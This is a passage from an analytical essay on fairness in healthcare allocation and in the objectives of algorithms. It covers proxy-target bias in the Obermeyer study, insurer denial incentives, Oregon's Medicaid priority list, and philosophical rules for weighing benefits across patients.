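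NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme and presented draft recommendations in September 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS* describes and largely welcomes them. The draft proposed a score based on need that would include quality of life and more clinical information than UKELD provides, and would not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also recommended an appeals process and a tool for calculating a patient's priority. It acknowledged that there is no validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose. At the end of the year, Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported that the committee had finished its work and that two named leads would lead its implementation. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranked most patients by the old score.

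The proposals would change the old target as well as repair it. A score based on need would treat a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old with the same symptoms more equally, but it still wouldn't count the extra decades the 30-year-old could live. It would satisfy someone who objected to the five-year limit because equally ill people should have equal priority, but it might disappoint someone who objected because the limit wastes life-years.

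### When cost stands in for illness

The best-known study of a proxy target in medicine is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). It examined a widely used commercial algorithm that helped choose patients for an American care management programme. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and easier access to appointments. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider others above a lower threshold.

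The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared the health of patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients' illnesses were more severe.

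The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But cost depends on how much care a person receives as well as on how ill they are. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients. Some Black patients had more difficulty reaching a doctor or paying for care, and some received less care from the doctors they saw. People who had gone without care in the past were therefore less likely to get extra help later.

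The researchers estimated that the share of Black patients among those the hospital put forward would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5% if it had chosen equally ill people from both groups. They also trained new models on the same data, changing only what each model predicted.

| What the model predicted | Black patients' share of the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
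| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% |

This is strong evidence about the target's effect, because the patients and their records were the same each time. The company that made the algorithm repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted health with cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients fell by 84%.

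The better target is still a proxy. A count of chronic illnesses leaves out undiagnosed ones, which people who rarely see doctors are likely to have more of. It also measures how ill someone is, not how much a nurse's help would improve their health. A patient with two badly managed illnesses might benefit more than a patient with five stable ones.

### How an insurer can leave out benefit

In care management, high predicted costs gave a patient more help. For an insurer deciding whether to pay for treatment, high costs are a reason to refuse. Suppose treatment $i$ costs $c_i$, there is a probability $q_i$ that the patient appeals a refusal and wins, and losing an appeal costs the insurer an extra amount $a$. Refusing the treatment then saves the insurer an average of

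$$(1 - q_i)\,c_i - q_i\,a.$$

Denying a $10,000 treatment saves $9,450 on average if the chance of a successful appeal is 5% and a successful appeal adds $1,000 in costs. The saving is the same whether the treatment would give the patient an extra week of life or an extra ten years, because the formula does not include the patient's benefit, $b_i$. Benefit could matter indirectly if patients with more to lose appealed more often, but very ill people may find it hardest to appeal.

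A system that aimed only to save an insurer money would refuse almost every request for treatment. Contracts, laws and the risk of losing customers prevent this, so patients depend on those constraints for protection that the objective does not give them. Insurers say that reviewing requests prevents useless or harmful treatment and keeps premiums down, which it sometimes does. The dispute is over whether some insurers use software as if saving money were the only aim.

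One much-disputed example is nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It compares a patient leaving hospital with similar past patients and predicts how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. Ross and Herman (2023), reporting for the medical news outlet STAT, found that naviHealth had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction. UnitedHealth says the program helps to plan care and does not decide what the insurer covers.

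If employees did have to meet that target, the prediction became an objective. The length of past stays depended partly on what insurers would pay for, just as past spending in the Obermeyer study depended on who could get care. If insurers ended earlier patients' stays too soon, the program would learn to predict short stays for new patients.

Families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They alleged that the company used nH Predict to overrule doctors, and that patients won more than 90% of their appeals against its refusals. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's documents had told members that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. At that stage, the judge was deciding only whether the allegations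 would support a legal claim if they were true.

According to the lawsuit, only about 0.2% of members appeal, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to do so. The 90% figure therefore can't show that 90% of all refusals were wrong, though it does suggest that many people with good cases never appealed.

Official investigations have documented refusals of care more clearly than the role software played in them. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee, found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating parts of its review process during those years, but the timing does not prove that automation caused the rise. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined a sample of refusals by private Medicare insurers and found that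 13% of the refused requests for advance approval had met Medicare's coverage rules. This is good evidence of wrongful refusals, but the inspector general did not separate decisions that involved an algorithm from the rest.

Insurers can refuse claims in bulk without advanced AI. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, described a system that checked whether a patient's diagnosis matched a list of accepted reasons for a test. Cigna's doctors then signed off refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. But patients could still be left with the bill, which might discourage them from having further tests.

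### The Medicare pilot's incentives

Medicare's WISeR pilot makes the financial incentive unusually easy to see. The name stands for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. As the companies that review requests receive a percentage $s$ of the savings, and lose the payment if the patient wins on appeal, a refusal earns them an average of

$$s\,(1 - q_i)\,c_i.$$

If a company's share of the savings were 15%, it would earn up to $1,500 for refusing a $10,000 procedure and no share for approving it. It would earn the same amount for refusing a useless procedure as for refusing one that would let the patient walk again.

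Medicare says in its defence that it chose procedures with a history of overuse. One is keyhole surgery for knee arthritis, which does little for most patients. Refusing a procedure that has no benefit saves public money and spares the patient an operation, so it serves both the payer and the patient. The incentive to refuse does harm when a request for a listed procedure is justified. A clinician must review each refusal, and companies can lose payment after an appeal, which gives them some reason to avoid mistakes, but only those that patients challenge. AI may not be the cause of the delays that hospitals report, since a company with the same contract and no AI would have the same incentive.

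A payer could include patients' benefit in the objective. Let $\lambda$ be the amount it is willing to pay for one QALY. It would then choose the treatments that maximise

$$\sum_i (\lambda\, b_i - c_i)\,x_i.$$

With $\lambda$ at $100,000 per QALY, the system would approve the $10,000 treatment for anyone who gained more than a tenth of a QALY. NICE's threshold works roughly this way for whole treatments. The payer would still have an incentive to underestimate $b_i$, so someone else would need to check its predictions.

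### Mistakes and disagreements about values

One way to judge a bad result is to ask whether someone who accepts the objective's stated aim would still call it a mistake. Such a person would call the predictions for liver patients with cancer a mistake, because nobody wanted the score to treat cancer as a sign of longer life. They would say the same about using cost to find the sickest patients. Better data or a different target can fix such faults, and people who disagree about what is fair can agree to fix them.

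The five-year limit is a mistake if the aim is to gain as many life-years as possible, but not if the aim is to save the people who would otherwise die soonest. Without the limit, a score that accurately counted every future year would often put a 30-year-old ahead of a 65-year-old who was closer to death, and some people would call that discrimination against the old.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the bias against younger patients. Collecting longer-term data would improve the predictions, but officials would still have to decide how much those later years should count. The scheme could instead require a certain mix of ages among recipients, but someone would have to decide what mix is acceptable. It could also stop using age, an option Narayanan and colleagues dislike, but it would then ignore that an older patient may be in more danger than a younger one with the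 same blood test results. Adding quality of life raises a similar problem. A validated questionnaire could measure how much someone suffers during three years on the list, but someone would still have to decide how much suffering should outweigh another patient's risk of death.

An insurer's aim may differ from the patient's, and better prediction does not solve this. An insurer that knew $b_i$ exactly could still leave it out of the objective, and a more accurate estimate of $q_i$ would help it find the patients least likely to appeal.

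## Adding small benefits to many against large benefits to few

An AI system that counts the right people and measures their benefits accurately still has to combine those benefits into a decision. Utilitarianism adds them up, which is why group B goes untreated. The arguments for adding are stronger than this result suggests, and philosophers who reject adding have struggled to find an equally consistent rule.

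### The case for adding

One argument for adding up benefits is impartiality. If relieving one person's pain is worth something, relieving a second person's equal pain should be worth just as much, whether or not the first person also gets relief. A hundred people's relief is then worth a hundred times one person's, and anyone who disagrees has to explain why the hundredth patient matters less than the first.

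Another argument for adding benefits is that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose the larger total. Suppose 110 people know only that 100 of them will end up in group A and ten in group B, with the same chance of every position. If the system treats A, each can expect 100/110 × 2 ≈ 1.8 QALYs. If it treats B, each can expect 10/110 × 10 ≈ 0.9. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1953 that a rational person would choose the higher average. Rawls thought people would protect themselves against the worst position instead. But someone less cautious could also choose B if they thought twenty more years of life were worth more than ten times what a member of A gains, even though the ratio in QALYs is five.

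In 1955 Harsanyi published a theorem that supports adding without any imaginary ignorance. Let $U_i(x)$ be person $i$'s utility from outcome $x$, on a scale where the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Let $W(x)$ be the same thing for a planner who chooses on everyone's behalf. The theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles are consistent, in the sense set out by the standard axioms of expected utility.
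2. The planner's preferences meet the same standard.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the planner, and if everyone prefers one of them, so does the planner.

It follows that, apart from a constant, the planner must be maximising a weighted sum:

$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i\, U_i(x).$$

The proof is short in outline. By the third premise, $W$ can depend only on the list of everyone's utilities, so $W = f(u)$, where $u$ is that list. Now toss a fair coin between an outcome with utilities $u$ and one with utilities $v$. Each person's expected utility is halfway between the two, and by the second premise so is the planner's. Therefore

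$$f\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}u + \tfrac{1}{2}v\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}f(u) + \tfrac{1}{2}f(v),$$

and the same holds for any other odds. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves this way. To get equal weights, Harsanyi needed two further assumptions, that utilities are comparable between people and that the planner treats everyone alike.

Anyone who rejects the sum therefore has to reject one of these assumptions. Some critics reject the second because, under it, a planner cannot prefer tossing a coin between two patients to just picking one.

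The theorem also gives less support to adding QALYs than it seems to. Harsanyi's utilities come from people's attitudes to risk. If someone's utility equalled their QALYs, they would be indifferent between ten years in full health for certain and an even chance of twenty years or immediate death. Many people would take the certain ten years. For them, the first years gained are worth more than later ones, so a sum of their utilities could favour group B where a sum of QALYs favours group A.

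### Oregon's list

The sum counts every benefit, however small. Suppose a mild headache lowers someone's health score by 0.1 for one day, and surgery for appendicitis would give a young adult 50 more years in full health. Preventing 182,500 headaches is then worth exactly as much as the surgery, so a system that maximizes the sum would let the patient die to prevent 182,501. Oregon's is the best-known government attempt to rank treatments by this kind of calculation.

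In 1987 Oregon stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia who needed a bone marrow transplant, died that December. *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* (Perry and Hotze, 2011) reports that John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate, argued that thousands of poor Oregonians lacked even basic care. A 1989 law offered Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty level and planned to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. An eleven-member commission would rank the treatments, and the legislature would decide how much of the list to fund.

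The commission asked hundreds of specialists what each treatment achieved, and surveyed 1,001 residents about how bad different conditions were. It then ranked treatments by cost relative to the size and duration of the expected improvement. DiPrete and Coffman, in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, explain that cheap, effective treatments for minor conditions, such as crooked teeth from thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious ones. The best-known example is tooth capping, which Perry and Hotze say the state might have covered while refusing emergency surgery for appendicitis. Baron and Ubel (2001), in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, say more cautiously that the two were in about the same part of the list.

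Baron and Ubel give an example in which one treatment costs $100 and yields 0.01 QALYs, while another costs $10,000 and yields 1 QALY. Both cost $10,000 per QALY, so they rank equally, even though spending $10,000 on the first gives a hundred people almost nothing each, while spending it on the second may save a life.

The commissioners, both doctors and non-doctors, rejected the result. They sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, followed by maternity care, and treatments that bring little or no improvement came last. The commissioners then ordered the treatments within each category by cost and effectiveness, and moved individual items by hand when the order still looked wrong.

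Bad data may have been part of the problem with Oregon's 1990 Medicaid list, though its troubles are often attributed to people refusing to give up lifesaving treatment for dental care. In *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, Tengs, Meyer and colleagues compared the list with published estimates of what the same treatments cost and achieved. The correlation was −0.08, so the list bore almost no relation to those estimates.

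Baron and Ubel suggest that psychology also played a part. They asked 70 people online to rate 16 treatments, taking cost into account, and then showed them a ranking based on their own answers. People tended to want the expensive, highly beneficial treatments moved up, apparently because they paid less attention to cost when looking at a list. The effect was small, and 23 of the 70 changed nothing. People also overstate minor problems when they rate them on a scale. Participants in an earlier study gave a pea-sized, almost painless cyst on the hand an average health score of 92 out of 100. Taken literally, this means that curing 13 cysts does more good than saving one life, if the benefits last equally long. This error is small for one patient but becomes large when benefits are added up across everyone who has a cyst.

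### The federal objection

The revised list of 1991 had 709 items, and the legislature funded the first 587, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. Oregon needed federal permission to use the list, and the Department of Health and Human Services refused it in a letter of 3 August 1992. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces the letter. The department objected that the ranking valued a disabled person's life less than other people's, contrary to the new Americans with Disabilities Act. It said the telephone survey had turned "stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities" into numbers. Oregon had replied that the survey's influence was limited, but the state's own analysis showed that giving every condition the same score of 0.5 would move more than 120 services by at least 30 places, and one by 161.

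The letter therefore objected to the health scores, which was Harris's complaint about QALYs, and did not address adding small benefits. It also objected that the state would cover liver transplants for other kinds of cirrhosis but not for cirrhosis caused by alcohol. *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer 1997) calls the grounds for the refusal "somewhat questionable" and reports that some Oregonians suspected election-year politics.

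The commission removed the survey and ranked treatments by how much they reduced the chance of death or disability. About 85% of items kept almost the same rank. The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993, and within about three years of its launch in 1994, the plan had added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid. Most of the treatments it did not cover did little good. The ranking therefore helped widen access, but only after the commission had stopped using a single calculation to set the order.

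That system is now ending. A 2024 measure forbids the commission's successor to rely on QALYs when it decides what to cover, according to the Oregon Legislature's *Behavioral Health and Health Care* (2024). The federal government has also given Oregon until 1 January 2027 to stop refusing treatments because of their rank. In 2026 the state funded 470 of the list's 641 lines, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *CMS Phase-out Plan for the Waiver Authority Related to the Prioritized List* (2026). From January 2027 it will also pay for medically necessary treatment of conditions such as tension headaches. The state expects the extra coverage to raise its payments to health plans by only 0.7%.

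### Whether numbers count at all

The most radical alternative to adding up benefits is to deny that the number of people helped matters. In a 1977 paper, the philosopher John Taurek imagined a drug that could save either one person who needs the whole supply or five people who each need a fifth of it. He would toss a coin, reasoning that nobody suffers five deaths and that each of the five would lose no more by dying than the one would.

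Most philosophers think this goes too far. If a doctor can save either Ann or Bob, but not both, their claims are equal and the doctor can toss a coin. If the doctor could save Carol along with Bob but still tossed a coin, Carol's life would make no difference to the decision. This gives a reason to save the larger group when everyone stands to lose the same amount, and it doesn't require adding up welfare. It doesn't yet cover benefits of different sizes.

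T. M. Scanlon took up those cases in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is lying under fallen equipment that is giving him painful electric shocks in the transmitter room of a television station. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, but waiting until it ends would leave him in agony for an hour. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. On his theory, a principle is unacceptable if someone could reasonably reject it, and people can object only on their own behalf. No single viewer has a complaint that compares with Jones's, and the viewers can't combine theirs.

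Frances Kamm added that some benefits are too small even to break a tie. Suppose a doctor can either save one patient's life, or save another patient's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. If the doctor added up the benefits, the sore throat would decide who lives. Kamm considers the sore throat irrelevant in this choice, because the first patient should not lose an equal chance of survival over something so minor.

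A health service could put the most serious need first. Symons (2019), in *Meeting Needs and Respecting Persons*, defends this rule for life-saving treatment and rejects adding claims together. Group B would then get the money, whether A had a hundred members or a million. But by the same reasoning, the service would save one person from death rather than any number of people from paralysis, which many people find as hard to accept as the opposite extreme.

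### Voorhoeve's test

Limited aggregation tries to avoid both extremes. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls his version "Aggregate Relevant Claims". A patient's claim to treatment is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim against it. The system should then choose the option with the largest total of claims that count. If $s_i$ is the strength of person $i$'s claim, and $r_i$ is 1 when that claim is relevant and 0 when it isn't, it maximises

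$$\sum_i r_i\, s_i\, x_i.$$

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes a test for whether a claim is relevant, in which one imagines being the patient with the weaker claim. This patient cares about themselves as much as morality allows and about strangers as little as it allows, and can use their own resources either to treat themselves or to meet the strongest competing claim. If the patient could permissibly treat themselves, their claim is relevant.

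Someone about to become paraplegic would be permitted to use a treatment to prevent it, even if the same treatment could save a stranger's life, although giving it up would be admirable. Paraplegia can therefore be weighed against death, and preventing enough cases of it can outweigh saving one person. Someone with a headache would not be permitted to cure it and let the stranger die, so curing any number of headaches cannot outweigh saving a life.

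Many people seem to agree with both judgments. In an online survey of 532 people, 63.9% said that preventing enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a young adult's life, but that preventing headaches could not, however many. Only 4.1% gave the utilitarian answer, that preventing enough of either could outweigh the life. But most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the result is weak evidence about what the general public thinks.

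The allocation in the three-group example depends first on whether a member of A could permissibly treat their own condition instead of saving a member of B. If not, A's claims are not counted and the whole budget goes to B. If so, everyone's claim counts, and the result depends on how strong the claims are.

| Judgment about A's claims | Who gets the budget |
|---|---|
| Not relevant to B's | Group B |
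| Relevant, and each of B's is less than ten times as strong | Group A |
| Relevant, and each of B's is more than ten times as strong | Group B |

Measured by QALYs alone, B's claims are five times as strong as A's, so A is preferred whenever its claims are relevant. Giving extra weight to people who are worse off could reverse that result.

We can't tell from the figures for A whether its claims are relevant. A gain of 0.2 for ten years might mean relief from pain that would stop someone working, or it might mean climbing stairs more easily. Keeping a drug for yourself seems acceptable in the first case and much less so in the second. Since both gains have the same value in QALYs, a system given only $b_i$ can't apply the test. Its designers would have to decide which conditions are relevant to which others, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

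### Do unchosen options matter?

Under limited aggregation, the ranking of two options can change when a third becomes available. Voorhoeve discusses an example in which losing a finger is serious enough to weigh against paraplegia but not against death. Preventing a thousand cases of paraplegia outweighs saving one life, and saving a billion fingers outweighs preventing a thousand cases of paraplegia. If a health service can only choose between the fingers and the paraplegia, it saves the fingers. If it could also save one person from death, the fingers no longer count, so it prevents the paraplegia instead, even though it still doesn't save the dying person.

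Critics find it strange that an option nobody will choose should determine the choice between the other two. Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality sometimes works this way. Suppose you have a spare room and decide, permissibly, not to take in an asylum seeker because you value your privacy. Then a friend you once promised to host asks to stay. You can't break that promise just to keep your privacy, but you may break it to do something much better, such as housing the asylum seeker. The friend's request changes what you should do, even though he never gets the room.

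The example shows that an unchosen option can matter, but a public health service would find this hard to defend. If a new drug for a fatal disease became available and the service decided not to buy it, patients about to have hand surgery could lose their operations to patients with spinal injuries. The ranking is also circular when the options are compared two at a time, because fingers rank above paraplegia, paraplegia above death, and death above fingers. No fixed list like Oregon's could represent this ranking, so an AI system could follow the rule only by recalculating its scores each time the options changed.

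### A dilemma about mixed groups

Most large programmes prevent both deaths and minor injuries, so real choices are rarely between preventing only one or the other. Joe Horton argues that limited aggregation fails in such cases whichever way its defenders develop it. Hart sets out the two ways of developing it in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, and Voorhoeve's numbers can illustrate both.

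Suppose first that a death on one side cancels a death on the other. Preventing one death takes priority over saving a billion fingers, and preventing a thousand cases of paraplegia takes priority over preventing one death. If we combine the two losing options and the two winning ones, the choice is between saving a billion fingers plus preventing one death, and preventing a thousand cases of paraplegia plus one death. The deaths cancel, and saving the fingers takes priority over preventing the paraplegia, so the two losing options together beat the two winning ones.

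If the deaths instead don't cancel, fingers never count while someone on the other side is dying. Saving a billion fingers takes priority over preventing a thousand cases of paraplegia. But if the first option would also save two lives and the second only one, the fingers no longer count. The choice is then between saving two lives and saving one life plus preventing a thousand cases of paraplegia. The second option now takes priority, even though more lives were added to the first.

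Hart denies that this refutes limited aggregation. Someone who is sure that no number of headaches can outweigh a life may reasonably accept an odd result in a contrived case. But mixed groups are normal in a hospital, so designers would have to choose which kind of odd result to accept.

### Where to draw the line

A boundary between relevant and irrelevant claims can also make small differences matter too much. Suppose designers ignore any benefit smaller than a fifth of the largest one at stake. Each member of A gains 2 QALYs, exactly a fifth of what a member of B gains, so A's 200 QALYs count in full and A gets the money. If a new study lowered the estimate of A's gain to 1.99 QALYs each, none of A's 199 QALYs would count.

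Defenders of the relevance boundary can say that it is vague, like the limit on how selfish a person may be, and that vague boundaries are common in ethics. They can also say that any rule has a tipping point. The utilitarian sum switches from A to B when the gain to each person in A falls below 1 QALY. But the two groups' totals are almost equal at that point, so a small measurement error does little harm by utilitarian standards. At the relevance boundary, the same error can exclude a hundred people's claims. Designers could make the change less abrupt by reducing a claim's weight gradually as it gets smaller, but they would then have to justify the weight given to claims of every size.

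Daniel Hausman objects that every existing health service would be unacceptable under limited aggregation, because they all treat minor ailments while some patients die for lack of money. Voorhoeve has two replies. Minor illnesses occasionally become serious, as when a cold leads to a dangerous lung infection, so treating many of them prevents some severe harm. Taxpayers may also be willing to pay more for a service that covers their own minor complaints, in which case the money isn't taken from the care of dying patients. The second reply is weaker for a programme like Medicaid, whose patients mostly aren't the people who fund it. For that reason, Voorhoeve thinks the anger at Oregon's first list confirms his view, but the bad data and people's tendency to overlook costs could also explain much of it.

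### Millions of small risks

Voorhoeve's test assumes that the outcomes are certain, but an AI system in a busy hospital mostly makes decisions whose outcomes are uncertain. It might postpone one patient's blood test so that a nurse can bring another patient a painkiller sooner. The delay might raise the first patient's risk of death by one in a million, while the painkiller prevents a day of mild headache.

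If the system makes this decision ten million times, about ten people die so that ten million others can avoid a headache, a trade that Voorhoeve's rule forbids when it is offered all at once. Yet each decision looks harmless on its own. If the first patient would otherwise live another 50 years in full health, the added risk takes away 0.00005 QALYs on average, less than a fifth of what the headache takes away. The headache also seems relevant, because most people would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to avoid one.

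The utilitarian sum doesn't have this problem. It supports both the single decision and the whole series, in which patients gain about 2,740 QALYs and lose 500. This is an advantage for a system that has to behave consistently in thousands of hospitals. But someone who thinks ten lives are worth more than any number of headaches will think the sum supports the wrong choice in both cases.

Defenders of limited aggregation could judge the series as a whole and forbid it. Applied strictly, this approach would also forbid painkillers that have a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal reaction, if enough people took them. But the two cases differ in who benefits from the risk. Someone who takes a painkiller accepts a tiny risk for their own relief and can reasonably think it worthwhile, while the patient whose blood test is late gets nothing in return. This difference grows with repetition if the risks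 keep falling on the same kind of patient, such as people with a rare disease whose tests are always the easiest to postpone. If everyone is sometimes the patient with the headache and sometimes the one waiting for a test, most people gain over a lifetime, and Harsanyi's argument from ignorance describes their real situation fairly well.

Judging the series as a whole also requires deciding which decisions to include. If a hundred hospitals each make a hundred thousand of these decisions, each hospital can expect a tenth of a death and can truthfully say that it will probably harm nobody. A company or health service that runs the same software in all of them can expect ten deaths, so it has less excuse for judging each decision separately.

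## Priority to the worst off, responsibility and equal chances

Limited aggregation protects group B by not counting some of group A's claims. Designers who want to count everyone's claims can instead give more weight to benefits for people who are badly off.

### Extra weight for the worse off

This view, called prioritarianism, became widely known through a 1991 lecture by Derek Parfit. Parfit used Thomas Nagel's case of a parent with one healthy child and one with a serious health condition. The family could move to the city, where the ill child would get treatment, or to the suburbs, where the healthy child would be better off. Parfit gave the healthy and ill children welfare levels of 20 and 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburbs. The suburbs have the higher total, but many people would choose the city because the ill child is so much worse off.

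The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the standard formula. If $y_i$ is person $i$'s welfare, the best outcome is the one with the largest

$$\sum_i g(y_i),$$

where $g$ is strictly increasing and strictly concave, meaning that it always rises with welfare but rises more and more slowly. The formula doesn't settle even Nagel's case. If $g$ is the square root, the suburbs still win, by 8 to 7.63. If $g(y) = -1/y$, which flattens faster, the city wins, by −0.150 to −0.151. A prioritarian therefore also has to decide how much priority the worse off should get.

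Parfit distinguished this view from a belief in equality. A prioritarian gives extra weight to a patient's benefit because the patient is badly off, whether or not anyone else is better off. Parfit compared this to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. An AI system with the objective of reducing inequality in health could score better by withholding treatment from healthier patients, which would help nobody. A prioritarian objective never rewards this, because any loss of welfare lowers the weighted total.

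The simplest way to apply the idea to groups A and B is to multiply B's benefits by a fixed weight. The same money buys twice as many QALYs in A as in B, so the system treats B first if B's QALYs count more than twice as much as A's. NICE's highest severity weight, 1.7, would not be enough if A's QALYs had a weight of 1, because B's 100 QALYs would count as 170 against A's 200.

Budgeting influenced that weight as much as ethics did. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues explain in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* that NICE chose its weights and cut-offs so that the average weight would match that of an older rule for patients near the end of life, which kept the change roughly cost-neutral. Of 91 decisions under the new system, 59 gave no extra weight, 22 used a weight of 1.2 and 10 used 1.7.

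Unlike a fixed weight, a concave function makes each QALY a person gains count for less than the one before. Suppose each member of A would have 6 QALYs left without treatment and 8 with it, while each member of B would have none without treatment and 10 with it.

| Function $g(y)$ | Gain from treating A | Gain from treating B |
|---|---|---|
| $y$ (the utilitarian sum) | 200 | 100 |
| Square root of $y$ | 37.9 | 31.6 |
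| Cube root of $y$ | 18.3 | 21.5 |

With the square root, the system still leaves B to die. The first QALY for someone in B counts for a great deal, but later ones count for less, because a person who has gained eight is as well off as a treated member of A. On average, B's QALYs carry only 1.67 times the weight of A's. With the cube root the ratio is 2.36, which is high enough for B to get the money.

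### Helping the worst off first

Maximin gives the worst off absolute priority. It chooses the allocation that makes the lowest welfare level as high as possible:

$$\max_x\ \min_i\ y_i(x).$$

Under maximin, the system treats all of B and gains 100 QALYs, half as many as it would gain by maximizing the sum. It would make the same choice if A had a million members.

Maximin gives an odd result if the budget is slightly smaller, at 90 units. The system could then save nine people in B, but the tenth would still die. The lowest welfare level would be zero whether it saved nine people or none, so maximin ranks the two options equally. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second worst-off person in each outcome, then the third, and so on.

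Leximin is still extreme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical group of people who all have a serious chronic illness, and one of them also has occasional tension headaches. A pill could either stop this person's headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone else of the illness. Under leximin, the pill goes to the person with headaches, however many others there are. In a hospital, this would mean spending almost without limit on the worst-off patient as long as treatment did that patient any good.

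### Who is worst off?

These rules also depend on what counts as being badly off. Suppose a hospital has one bed and three patients, each of whom would gain ten years from treatment. Edith is 72, has been healthy until now and will die this week without treatment. Frank is 45 and has been ill since birth, so he has had only 15 QALYs, and he will die within a year without treatment. Grace is 19, has always been healthy and will die within two years without treatment.

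| Meaning of "worst off" | Who gets the bed |
|---|---|
| Sickest now | Edith |
| Worst over a whole life | Frank |
| Youngest | Grace |

Treating the sickest first is common for organs from deceased donors. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, notes that transplanting patients before they become so ill might produce better results overall. But passing over the sickest makes people feel that society could abandon them too. The rule's weakness is that it considers only the present, so Frank loses the bed to Edith because he has a few more months to live than she does, even though he has had a far worse life.

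John Harris's fair innings argument holds that everyone has an equal claim to life-saving treatment until they have lived a reasonable span, after which they should give way to people who haven't. Harris suggested about 70 years, and Savulescu suggests that the figure might now be 80 or 85. With a limit of 70, Frank and Grace would have equal claims to the bed, and both would come before Edith. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, describes the underlying feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of health and that anyone who gets more is living on borrowed time. If healthy life matters, and not just age, Frank has a stronger claim than Grace.

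Fair innings gives no priority to the young as such. If a hospital could give 20 more years to either a 35-year-old or a 50-year-old, both Harris and a utilitarian would treat their claims as equal. Savulescu reports that the public strongly preferred the younger patient in such a case. Whole-life prioritarianism can explain this preference, because without treatment the younger patient will have had 35 years of life and the older patient 50.

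Other philosophers doubt that dying younger is always worse. Ronald Dworkin argued that an adolescent's death is worse than a baby's, because it wastes the plans and effort that the adolescent and others have already put into that life. On this view, priority would rise through childhood and fall in later life.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals had to decide whether to consider patients' age when allocating treatment. *Systemising triage* reports that the intensive care society for Australia and New Zealand favoured patients who had lived through fewer stages of life, but only when clinical priority was similar. Guidelines in Canada and Pakistan made similar suggestions. Belgium's bioethics committee rejected the idea, as did Spain's health ministry, which thought it violated equal human dignity.

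A common reply is that age differs from race or sex because everyone who is old was once young, so an age rule can treat everyone the same over a lifetime. *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels’ Just health* (Brauer, 2008) examines Daniels's version of this argument, which separates fairness between age groups from fairness between generations. A person planning a whole life might sensibly choose more care in youth and less in old age. The reply works only if the rule lasts. People who were already 75 when it began would lose treatment without ever having benefited from the rule.

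NICE measures severity in two ways, which avoids choosing one meaning of "worst off", and uses whichever measure gives the higher weight. Absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs a patient loses compared with a typical person of the same age and sex, and proportional shortfall is the fraction lost. A five-year-old who can expect 12 QALYs instead of 25, with future years counting for less than present ones, loses 13 QALYs. That is enough for a weight of 1.2, although the loss of 52% would earn no extra weight on the proportional measure. A 70-year-old who can expect 0.4 QALYs instead of 9 loses only 8.6, but this is 96% of the total and earns a weight of 1.7. Wailoo and colleagues found that every decision with the top level of absolute shortfall concerned patients under 20, while average proportional shortfall peaked soon after 60.

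A system that compared whole lives would also need data on each patient's past health. Someone who could rarely afford a doctor has few illnesses on record, so the system might count years of untreated illness as good health and lower that patient's priority.

### Equal chances

Someone who rejects all these rankings might give everyone the same chance. In the three-group example, tossing a coin between A and B gives all 110 people a 50% chance of treatment. The expected gain is

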